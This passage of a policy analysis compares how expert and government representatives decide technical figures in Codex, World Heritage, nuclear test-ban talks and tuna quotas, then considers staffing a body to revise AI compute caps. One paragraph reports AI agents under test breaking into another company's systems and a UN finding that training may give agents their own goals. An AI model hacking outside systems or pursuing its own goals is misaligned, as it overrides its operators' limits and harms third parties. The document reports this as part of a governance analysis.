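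Consumers International's *The Role of Science and "Other Factors" in Codex Decisions* (1998) argued that value choices also enter the scientists' work. JECFA considers only residues from drugs that farmers use as recommended, and leaves misuse to national inspectors. This division of labour is sensible, but a government with few inspectors might want a wider margin of safety. If experts made the final decision, they would make such choices for that government, possibly without noticing.

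Instructed representatives are also accountable at home. After the ractopamine vote, the EU's agriculture ministers received a report on it, described in the Council of the EU's *Ractopamine* (2012), and the member states' ambassadors in Brussels ordered work on a response. Ministers can replace a delegate who ignores their policy, and voters can eventually replace the ministers. An independent scientist whose advice proves unpopular faces no comparable process. Her independence protects her judgment, but it also keeps the people affected by her advice from holding her to account.

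Secret ballots weaken the argument that instructed representatives are accountable. In 2012 neither voters nor governments could check how a delegate had voted, although secrecy may also have protected small countries from pressure by large trading partners. To be accountable, instructed representatives should normally vote in public. The case for secrecy is stronger for independent experts, whose own governments may punish them for their votes.

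A representative can also commit a state to action. Three days before the World Heritage Committee's 2021 session, Italy banned cruise ships from the main waterways of central Venice, and the committee then decided not to list the city as endangered. Experts could recommend the ban, but only the government could impose it, and a body of governments was well placed to bargain for it. The value of such bargains depends on whether the committee enforces them. At the same session, the committee also kept Budapest off the endangered list in return for a promise of dialogue, although Hungary had gone ahead with reconstruction on the castle hill after the committee told it to stop in 2019.

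Officials often know best what their country can carry out. A food standard that requires expensive laboratory tests may be useless where few laboratories exist. Codex Alimentarius' *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science* allow delegates to consider feasibility, especially in developing countries. National delegations may also have information that the experts lack. China's studies of pigs' lungs led JECFA to examine a tissue that earlier studies had not covered, although they did not change its conclusion. Independent experts could get such information by asking for it, so it is a better reason to consult governments than to let them decide.

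Finally, governments are more likely to apply a rule that they helped to make. State representatives adopted the ractopamine standard on the scientists' advice by a majority of two votes. Immediately after the vote, the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) reaffirmed the EU's opposition, and one of the world's largest markets remained unwilling to accept meat produced with the drug.

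### Legitimate overrides and traded favours

These arguments justify overruling experts on matters outside their expertise, or on the basis of information the experts did not have, but not whenever a government finds it convenient. A useful test is whether the representative could give the same reason for a country to which his government owed nothing.

The objection to growth promoters passes that test reasonably well. The EU applied its ban to its own farmers as well as to foreign ones, so it accepted a cost for its policy, even if the ban also kept out competing imports. The policy less clearly justified blocking a standard for everyone else. Codex principles let members who agree about health but differ on other matters decline to accept a standard "without necessarily preventing the decision". The EU answered that this option offered little protection, because exporters could use the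 standard against its ban in a trade dispute. Both positions are defensible. The claim that the drug might be unsafe, however, concerned the question that JECFA had been set up to answer, so the right response was to send JECFA better evidence.

Some World Heritage overrides also had a fair explanation. In 2021, Hungary withdrew from a joint nomination of Roman frontier sites along the Danube two weeks before the session, leaving 77 of the original 175 parts, in Austria, Germany and Slovakia. ICOMOS had supported the full nomination but wanted a year to assess what remained. The committee voted 15 to three in a secret ballot to inscribe the reduced site. None of the three remaining countries had a seat on the committee, and Brumann thought most members considered it unfair to punish them for Hungary's decision. Norway warned of a dangerous precedent. The majority's reason would apply to any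 country in the same position, though a one-year delay would have done little harm.

The decision on the Great Barrier Reef is a much clearer case of a traded favour. Experts proposed listing the reef as endangered after three mass bleaching events in five years had affected two-thirds of its corals. Australia, a committee member, sent its environment minister to several other members' capitals and took nine of their ambassadors snorkelling. The committee left the reef off the list. The head of Spain's delegation later told a journalist that he had supported Australia in return for its support for Madrid's Paseo del Prado and Buen Retiro, a boulevard and park whose listing the experts wanted to defer. He said international diplomacy required this.

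Australia argued that no single state can stop climate change, which is a reason other countries could share. But the coral in Queensland had no bearing on whether a boulevard in Madrid deserved listing, and three years earlier Australia had promised not to support listing sites against expert advice. None of the arguments for instructed representatives applies to such an exchange, because it involved no value choice about heritage and drew on no special knowledge of the sites.

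Accountability at home can even encourage these exchanges. Spanish voters may reward a government that wins a title for Madrid, but few voters anywhere will punish one for making the List less selective, a harm that all the governments share. In Codex, by contrast, meat exporters and importers want opposite things. If one side misrepresents the science, the other has a reason to expose it, and neither can easily trade favours for the other's consent.

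This difference affects which safeguards would work. Codex principles require delegates to document any non-scientific factor they rely on, and to support claims about economic interests with figures. The World Heritage Committee could adopt a similar rule and stop members from voting on their own sites. The voting ban would have kept Spain out of the decision on Madrid, but Australia could still have voted for Madrid and Spain could still have voted on the reef. Requiring a larger majority would not help much either, because 15 of the 21 members once jointly proposed a softer decision on building work near a mausoleum in Kazakhstan, although Kazakhstan had no seat on the committee. Where nearly all governments benefit from leniency, a more effective rule would keep the experts' advice in force unless the experts had made a factual or procedural error, and let someone other than the governments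 decide whether they had.

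## Government scientists negotiating a technical number

The Codex Commission and the World Heritage Committee start from advice that others have written. Sometimes governments skip that stage and send their own scientists to agree on a figure. These scientists have to bargain as well as weigh the evidence, because the figure will bind the states that sent them. American and Soviet scientists did this in the late 1950s, when they tried to design a system for detecting nuclear tests. Japanese and Australian scientists did it in the 1990s, over how much southern bluefin tuna their countries' fleets could catch.

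### The two sides in Geneva

In 1958 the United States insisted that a ban on nuclear tests would need a system for detecting violations, and President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on one before diplomats negotiated the ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had argued that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he agreed to the expert talks in May. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, with scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other.

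The American members held different views on a test ban. According to Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Ernest Lawrence opposed one, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and James Fisk, who led the Western side, counted as neutral. Fisk was a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories and Bacher a university physicist, so neither was a career official. The US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told them to treat their work as "a purely scientific technical job". Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history based on the negotiating records and interviews, found this a fairly accurate summary of their instructions. The Americans did have to ask for a "worldwide" network, so that it would cover China without naming a government the United States did not recognise. But nobody told them how large a secret test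 the United States could tolerate missing.

The Soviet team, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin, as a full member. Tsarapkin did not speak in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he had a crucial role. Herbert Scoville, an adviser to the Western side, described the conference in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article that the CIA later released. He wrote that the Soviets asked for a day's delay during the opening argument over the agenda, "obviously to obtain instructions", and later held up a decision on sampling the air by aircraft for several weeks, apparently for the same reason.

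The Americans resembled government-designated experts, while the Soviets were closer to instructed representatives. If instructions were the main source of national bias, the Americans should have been much less biased than the Soviets.

### From 650 stations to 170

Underground tests were the hardest to detect. They may release no radioactive debris, and their seismic waves look much like those of a small earthquake. The main way to tell the two apart was by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, whereas an earthquake usually pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so an initial pull recorded at any station means the event was an earthquake. Background noise can hide this first movement when the signal is faint, so the stations must not be too far apart. To work out the spacing, the scientists had measurements from only one deep underground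 test, the American Rainier explosion of September 1957, which had a yield equivalent to 1.7 kilotons of TNT.

Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 stations around the world. The Western scientists calculated that these would identify 90% of 20-kiloton underground explosions, half of 5-kiloton ones and only 5% of 1-kiloton ones. Two young Americans, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, then calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of 1-kiloton explosions if five stations had to record a clear first movement.

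On 5 August William Penney of Britain presented a third design, with about 170 land stations. It would recognise about 90% of continental earthquakes as natural if they were as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to 1 kiloton. According to Scoville, a 5-kiloton system needed 130 stations by Soviet methods and 160 to 170 by Western ones. Raising the threshold from 1 kiloton to 5 had cut the Western figure by about three-quarters, leaving a technical disagreement of 30 or 40 stations. Most of the original gap came from a political choice about how much risk of cheating to accept.

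Fisk suggested a report describing all three systems and leaving the choice to governments, but Fedorov would accept only one. Fisk tried desperately to learn from Washington whether the third system was safe enough for the United States, but got no assurance. On 11 August the two sides agreed to recommend it anyway. The final report called for 160 to 170 land stations, each with about 30 specialists, and about ten ships. It estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like explosions of about 5 kilotons. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each suspicious event, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*.

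Throughout the conference, the Soviets tended to make detection look easy, and the Western scientists stressed its difficulties. Each tendency suited the scientists' own side, because easier detection would require fewer foreigners on Soviet soil. But measurements could overcome these tendencies. When the Soviets proposed long detection ranges for sound waves in the air, three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the ranges were much shorter in practice. The Soviets accepted the Western draft with minor changes. This account comes mainly from Scoville, who was hardly neutral, though he thought the Soviets had a stronger technical position on radio signals than on the other methods, even without specific data to support their theory.

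### New data and a fourfold change

The United States set off several more underground explosions in October 1958, in the Hardtack II series. Their seismic signals were about 60% as large as the Rainier data had suggested, and the first movement was harder to see at long distances. American officials discussed the results on 30 December. An agenda paper in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* reported that, in the view of a group of seismologists, what the experts had written about 5 kilotons now applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". Fisk warned that further tests could raise or lower the estimate.

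The officials decided to tell the Soviets within a week, partly because some journalists already knew. On 5 January 1959 the American negotiators presented the data without proposing a response. The data meant that either the threshold would have to rise to about 20 kilotons, or the network would need more stations and inspections. Tsarapkin, now the chief Soviet negotiator, answered that new information could always turn up and that political talks needed a fixed basis. He had a point, since a treaty cannot change with every experiment. But the experts had settled on a figure without agreeing on how to revise it, so the only way to take account of new evidence was to reopen the bargain. The Soviet Union refused to discuss the data until November.

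### The same explosions, read two ways

Fisk and Fedorov led their delegations again when the scientists met from 25 November to 18 December 1959. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' conduct that the delegation could not accept any finding that made detection look harder than it had in 1958. The Americans had no instructions to disagree, but they knew how important strict controls were to their government.

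The central dispute was about the strength of the seismic signal from an explosion of a given size. Seismologists measure earthquakes by magnitude, which is a logarithmic scale. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so an explosion with a lower magnitude has to be distinguished from more earthquakes. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out readings from two Californian stations that were much lower than the rest, as well as those from every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where he considered magnitudes unreliable. The Americans kept all the readings. The two sides then fitted different formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons. The table gives both formulas and the magnitudes calculated from them for 1, 5 and 20 kilotons.

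| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Average magnitude of the 22-kiloton Blanca test | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Formula | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude at 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 |
| Magnitude at 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| Magnitude at 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| Earthquakes a year stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons but differ more for smaller explosions. Measurements of small explosions could have shown which formula was better, but the Soviets had left those out too. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a gap of 0.55 changes their number by a factor of about 3.5. Dividing the American figure of 25,000 by 3.5 gives about 7,100, close to the 7,400 that the Soviets first proposed. In their final report, the Soviets lowered their figure to 3,000.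 The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

The scientists also argued over instruments. The Soviets dismissed the new data because the American seismographs did not match the 1958 specifications, but the Russian and English texts of those specifications turned out to be open to different readings. The Americans built a seismograph to the Soviet reading and installed it in Oklahoma beside one like their own. When a small earthquake occurred within eight hours, the instrument built to the Soviet reading showed the first movement much less clearly, but the Soviet scientists did not change their position.

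The Soviets conceded more on the theory that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who supported one, both presented the theory, so their views on the ban cannot explain why they agreed on it. The Soviets first argued that a cavity would make little difference or might even strengthen the signal. After informal meetings, they accepted the calculations but maintained that nobody had shown the method would work in practice.

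After 21 meetings, the scientists could agree only on a short procedural report and a list of possible technical improvements, to which they attached three national statements. The British mostly sided with the Americans but differed on magnitudes and the number of earthquakes, the figures that mattered most for inspections. The British government was also keener on a ban than the American government was.

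Barth found that the American and Soviet scientists' positions matched their nationalities completely, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. He found no evidence in the records that the Soviets did not believe their own arguments. This makes such bias hard to deal with. Riznichenko could give a scientific reason for each reading he rejected, and a rule against taking instructions would not have forced him to include it.

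The American figures also had weaknesses. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American delegate, told Congress in 1960 that good records of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. He said the uncertainty in applying them to the whole world was considerably larger than the change caused by the new data. Until 1962 the United States estimated the number of Soviet earthquakes from records made in 1932 and 1936. With better data, it cut its estimate of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40, and of those above 4.0 from about 600 to 170. Other findings suggested that detection would be harder. An explosion in loose sediment, for example, gave a signal 14 times smaller than one in granite. Jacobson and Stein concluded that, on balance, detection was somewhat easier than most American scientists had thought in 1958, and that the cautious estimates of 1959 had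 been even further off.

By then American officials doubted that scientists could act apolitically in such talks. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed an International Scientific Commission to oversee a ban. Eight countries outside the two blocs had suggested a commission of scientists, but the Anglo-American draft made states the members and let them send whomever they liked. The treaty that the nuclear powers signed in 1963 avoided the problem by not covering underground tests.

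### One tuna stock, two forecasts

Southern bluefin tuna can live for about 40 years and breed late, so a depleted stock takes decades to recover. Australia, Japan and New Zealand created the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) in a 1993 treaty. Its members had to agree unanimously on a total catch limit, which had stood at 11,750 tonnes since 1989. All three countries accepted that the stock was severely depleted, but they disagreed about whether it was recovering. Japan, which had the largest share of the catch and the main market, wanted a higher limit.

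Much of the disagreement was about how many fish were in areas where nobody was fishing. Scientists judged the size of the stock largely from how many fish Japanese boats caught per thousand hooks, but the fleet had withdrawn from parts of the ocean. Suppose that boats once fished 100 squares on the map and now fish 40, and that they still catch ten fish per thousand hooks in each. The stock has not changed if the 60 abandoned squares hold as many fish as the others, but it has fallen by 60% if they are empty. The truth was probably somewhere in between, but scientists could not tell where from the catch records. Japanese scientists gave more weight to the optimistic assumption, while those from Australia and New Zealand gave more to the pessimistic one. Japan had an obvious interest in an optimistic forecast, but Australia's interest in a pessimistic one is less obvious because a low catch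 limit also restrained its own fleet.

Japan proposed to settle the question by fishing in the abandoned areas. The idea was reasonable in principle, but the experiment would kill fish on top of the agreed catch, and Japan could sell them. Australia and New Zealand argued that the design would not resolve the uncertainty and would slow any recovery. Japan went ahead alone in 1998, catching more than 1,400 extra tonnes, and again in 1999. The other two countries took the dispute to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In August 1999 the tribunal ordered all three to keep to their last agreed shares and to count experimental catches against them, though it said it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. A year later an arbitration panel decided that it had no jurisdiction and lifted the order.

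### What the outside scientists changed and missed

The commission then gave its scientific meetings independent chairs and added a small advisory panel of scientists from outside the member countries. The panel took part in the discussions, helped the national scientists reach agreement and could report its own view when they failed to. It also helped replace rival national forecasts with a shared computer model, which the scientists ran many times with different assumptions. A Japanese or Australian scientist could still argue that some assumptions were more likely than others, but everyone could see how much each assumption changed the result.

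A separate independent panel, not the advisory panel, discovered that the catch records were wrong. In 2006 it compared reported catches with sales in Japanese markets, according to *Assessment of IUU fishing for Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck 2012). The commission accepted that past catches might have been substantially higher than reported, possibly for up to 20 years, and Japan's quota fell from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000. Japan questioned how Australia estimated the weight of the live tuna it moved into farms, and a parallel review did not settle the matter.

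The unreported catch undermined both sides' assessments of the stock. If boats had taken far more fish than the records showed, the stock must have been larger or more productive than the scientists had assumed in their models to survive. But the catch rates came from the same fleet and might also have been wrong, and nobody could be sure in which direction. The national scientists had spent a decade arguing over how to interpret numbers that both sides should have doubted. The advisory panel could test their reasoning, but it depended on governments for the catch figures and had no power to inspect fish markets.

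Outside review was similarly limited when the CCSBT examined its performance in 2008. According to the commission, its members assessed themselves, and an independent expert, the American ambassador David Balton, then reviewed their self-assessment.

### A formula agreed in advance

The commission had meanwhile been working on a management procedure, a fixed rule that turns specified measurements into a catch limit. Scientists test each candidate rule on simulated stocks, some recovering well and others badly, and look for one that gives acceptable results in nearly all of them. Japanese and Australian scientists therefore no longer had to agree on which forecast was right. The commission chose a rule in 2005 but shelved it when the unreported catches came to light. *Salvaged pearls* (Kolody, Polacheck and colleagues, 2008) describes the attempt as "floundering" in its title.

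A second attempt succeeded in 2011. The new rule used Japanese catch rates and an aerial survey of young tuna off southern Australia, so it no longer relied only on fishing boats' reports. It set catch limits for three years at a time and changed them by no more than 3,000 tonnes from one period to the next. The commission tuned it to give a 70% chance that the breeding stock would reach 20% of its unfished size by 2035. Governments argued about that target, but they did so before anybody knew what catch the rule would produce in a given year.

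ASBTIA, the association of Australia's tuna industry, reported in 2014 that the scientific committee had unanimously recommended raising the global limit from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 14,647 in 2015. Governments phased in the first 3,000 tonnes of the increase over three years. The association's members stood to gain from the increase. Unanimity is also easier when the limit is rising, and a rule that ordered a deep cut would be a harder test. Still, scientists from the same national agencies could not agree on a forecast in the 1990s. In 2019 the commission adopted a successor rule that replaced the aerial survey with genetic methods of counting fish.

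### When data and formulas matter more than status

To reach a number, the scientists in both cases had to decide which readings to trust, which curve to fit and what to assume about places with no data. Each choice had a range of defensible answers. A scientist who always chose answers that moved the number in the same direction could end up far from a colleague's figure while staying within that range, and might not notice the pattern. Such a scientist is harder to outvote or discount than the reviewers who reported a plainly false figure in the earlier worked example ("How voting rules limit or magnify national bias"), because the scientist's method looks sound.

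Whether members were formally independent or instructed made surprisingly little difference. The Americans in Geneva had few instructions and the Soviets apparently had many, yet by 1959 both groups supported their governments' positions. Shared measurements narrowed the gap between the two sides in 1958 because over 200 observations of sound waves left little room for choice, but they failed to do so in 1959 because data from only a handful of explosions left much more. More data would probably have helped more than a stronger oath of independence.

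In the tuna case, the formula reduced disagreement even though the national scientists still worked for the same employers. The outside panel deserves some of the credit because it helped build the models the scientists used to test the formula. The failure of the first attempt showed that a formula must also rely on measurements that members cannot easily falsify.

Legal status matters more when a government wants to keep evidence out of a scientific meeting altogether. In *Politics and independent scientific advice in RFMO processes*, Polacheck (2012) describes a paper that was withdrawn from the scientific meetings of two international fisheries bodies, largely for political reasons, and considers political intervention in fisheries science relatively common. A scientist serving in a personal capacity could refuse an order to withdraw a paper, but an employer who owned the data might still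 be able to withhold them.

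## Staffing a body that reviews compute thresholds

A body that revised a limit on AI training compute would share the tuna scientists' main difficulty, because the companies it restricted would hold much of the evidence it needed. As of December 2026, no international body revises such a limit. A UN panel assesses research on AI but makes no rules, and an EU panel advises on rules for a single market. Researchers have drafted treaties that include a technical body, but no government has adopted any of them.

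### What the reviewers would decide

The reviewers' main task would be to estimate the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated it for 2012 to 2023 using more than 200 evaluations of language models. They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. On the central estimate, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall by a factor of eight in two years, to 1.25 × 10²⁴. It would have to fall to 3.6 × 10²³ if the halving time were five months, but only to 3.0 × 10²⁴ if it were 14. A government that wanted a loose cap could choose the last figure, which is more than eight times the lowest, and cite a respectable study to support it.

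The reviewers would also have to define training computation. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on text, 2 × 10²⁴ to improve it through trial and error, and 3 × 10²⁴ to generate artificial training data with an older model. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which exceeds a cap of 10²⁵, but it falls to 8 × 10²⁴ if generating the artificial data doesn't count. The recitals of the EU's AI Act count the computation used to generate such data. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is harder to classify. Training the small model may use a hundredth of the cap, although its abilities depend on the large model's training. If one country's developers rely on distillation more than another's, the definition matters to them as much as the estimate does.

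Neither the estimate nor the definition determines how much risk to accept. A cap that follows the central estimate is about as likely to be too loose as too strict. Governments that fear a catastrophe might want a 70% chance that the cap is strict enough, the probability the tuna commission chose for its target. If the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that would raise the yearly factor from 2.8 to about 3.3 and make the cap after two years about 9.4 × 10²³. The stricter cap would also stop some harmless models. Scientists can calculate how many, but they have no special authority to decide whether the extra safety is worth it.

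Political decisions are easier to separate from technical ones if governments make theirs first. They could choose which capability to restrict and how confident they want to be that the restriction works, and the reviewers would then estimate the compute threshold needed. The reviewers would still make some value judgments in choosing what to test. Better methods may reduce the computation needed for programming more than for biology, so the estimate depends on which abilities are tested.

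### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The closest existing model for staffing a body that reviews compute thresholds is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the panel, whose 40 members serve in their personal capacity for three years. They summarise existing research in annual reports and shorter thematic briefs. They may not prescribe policy or cover military uses, so they could not set a compute limit without a new mandate, but they have offered to take on new tasks if governments ask.

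Anyone could apply. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the UN's ITU, UNESCO and Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. Governments could suggest candidates, but none had a reserved seat, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation.

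The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that she also called the selection "nontransparent" and said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. The United States has the most AI computing power, and since it objects this strongly to a panel that only writes reports, persuading it to accept one that sets limits will be much harder.

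Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee because of his links to Russian institutions and his management role at a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Sberbank also develops AI models, so his employer has the interests of both a government and an AI developer. These ties do not show that he takes instructions. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could oppose him in the vote only by withholding its support from all 40 candidates.

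Governments disagreed about how independent of them the UN's AI panel should be. Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recounts that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely prevailed. Members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and no government or UN office approves their findings. By contrast, governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

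The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel to write its own. Before the members had met, the British delegate urged them to agree on how to draft reports and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

#### The July report and its critics

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments. It described the text as a "broad consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Maria Ressa, a journalist and co-chair of the panel, had told the General Assembly in June that national differences had caused little trouble, but that getting 40 people to agree had pulled the text towards the centre. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting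 of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). A summary of research can reasonably start from what everyone agrees on, but a compute limit set that way would be too loose.

A week after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They noted that the report named four donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and did not include the members' declarations of interest. They did not consider this evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They proposed publishing every declaration, setting up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal, and pooling donations so that no government's money paid for a particular report. They also wanted the panel to publish members' disagreements.

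The founding resolution partly explains the missing declarations. A June 2025 draft (UN General Assembly, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests. The final text requires disclosure at nomination and during the term, but it does not require the disclosures to be published. It also has no rule on when a member should withdraw from a discussion. Donors' contributions, however, must be public.

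The panel gave its fullest answer on conflicts of interest in the June session, before the criticism. The EU's delegate asked how the panel managed conflicts "in practice", since many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. In her closing remarks, Ressa replied that the UN had chosen members for balance, that they served as individuals, that they drafted collectively and left dissent visible, and that they would keep consulting every region. These safeguards are relevant, but none of them determines who decides whether a member has a conflict or what happens if one does. That October, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) still listed "structural opacity" among its objections.

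The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows why recusal matters. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published in October, reported its conclusion that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods could lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The panel's members include employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI, and of Microsoft, which has invested in it. The resolution would not have stopped any of these members from helping to judge the incident, though nothing suggests that they distorted the brief.

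The panel's arrangement for drafting staff would be worth copying in a body that reviews compute thresholds. The people who help edit and draft the panel's reports work for the United Nations University administratively but answer to the panel on content. This limits the influence of the UN digital office, which coordinates the panel's secretariat and has its own policy aims.

### The EU panel and the power to change a threshold

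The EU already has a procedure for changing a compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can amend the figure of 10²⁵ FLOP to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The threshold triggers extra duties for developers but bans nothing, so they have less reason to fight over it than over a treaty cap.

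The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then investigate. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) said the panel would also advise on which models to classify as posing systemic risk. The experts cannot change the threshold themselves, and the Commission does not have to follow their advice.

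The Commission selects the experts from applicants, and its rules on company ties are much stricter than the UN's. In the regulation that set up the panel, the European Commission (2025) wrote that experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and that their declarations of interest should be public. Experts must update their declarations when their circumstances change, and the AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks these obligations. Experts are paid for work they do at the AI Office's request. While the regulation was still a draft, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked for strict rules, arguing in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) that the panel should avoid even the appearance of a conflict.

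These rules would exclude at least five members of the UN panel: the employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank. But the EU's experts are less independent of the institution they advise. Under the European Commission's *Rules of procedure* (2025), they adopt their procedures by simple majority, but only on a proposal from their secretariat and with its agreement. An expert who said the AI Office was too lenient towards a large company would be criticising the office that requests her work and can dismiss her, though only for breaking the rules. No institution controls the UN panel's findings, but some of its members work for the companies it assesses.

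### Published treaty proposals

Several research groups have proposed international limits or oversight that would give technical staff more power than either panel has. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A Coalition Technical Body would help verify compliance and update the thresholds. Leading developers had already trained models well above the proposed limit, so the body's members would face intense pressure from the start.

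*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals and suggested a compute threshold above which developers would need rigorous oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development. Most of these institutes belong to governments, so their staff would resemble the government-designated experts on the pollutants committee. The staff would bring skills and access to secret information, but their home governments would control their jobs.

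Under a third model, an international organisation would certify whole countries rather than individual developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes this approach, which resembles ICAO's audits of national aviation authorities. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the international staff would judge only the regulators. Countries could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. The staff would need fewer company secrets, but one adverse finding could affect a country's entire AI industry, so its government would have a strong reason to influence the staff.

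The three models would need different rules for overriding the experts. If a technical body can change a cap itself, governments need a quick way to stop a serious mistake. If a network of institutes can pause a training run, the developer's home government will want a right of appeal. A certifying body can let importing countries decide how to respond, but the countries that depend most on the uncertified country's technology may do nothing.

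### Concentrated stakes, company ties and secret data

Older technical bodies have also regulated industries, such as airliner and endosulfan manufacturing, in which only a few countries had a large stake. AI is an extreme case. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in these two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

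Most countries have no leading developer to protect, so their reviewers should be less biased if favouritism depends on having something to gain. But these countries could not simply outvote the two main ones, because either of those could make the cap almost meaningless by leaving the treaty.

Nationality is also a poor guide to a member's interests. The UN panel has two Americans, both university professors. Its members at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce are nationals of France, Germany, Ethiopia and Italy, so the limit of two members per nationality does little to restrain the influence of US companies. Four other members, from Iran, Latvia, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis, teach at American universities. A professor may have no stake in any developer, but Oweke points out that the industry pays for much AI research, so university posts do not guarantee distance from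 it.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle than it was for most older bodies, because published papers may leave out developers' best training methods. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

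METR's estimate suggests how quickly old figures could become misleading. It does not directly measure efficiency, because models also improve when developers use more computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every four months instead of every eight, a cap would have to shrink by a factor of 64 over two years, rather than a factor of 8. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so reviewers should not rely on developers' reports about themselves.

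The company still has a serious reason for the redactions. If reviewers published a method that halved the compute needed for training, every developer could use it, and the cap would have to fall again. Publishing all the evidence could therefore speed up the progress that the treaty was meant to restrain. Even if only the reviewers saw it, an American company would have to show its methods to a Chinese reviewer, or the reverse. METR saw the evidence because Anthropic agreed to share it, whereas a treaty body would need a legal right of access and a way to protect what it learned.

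### One possible design

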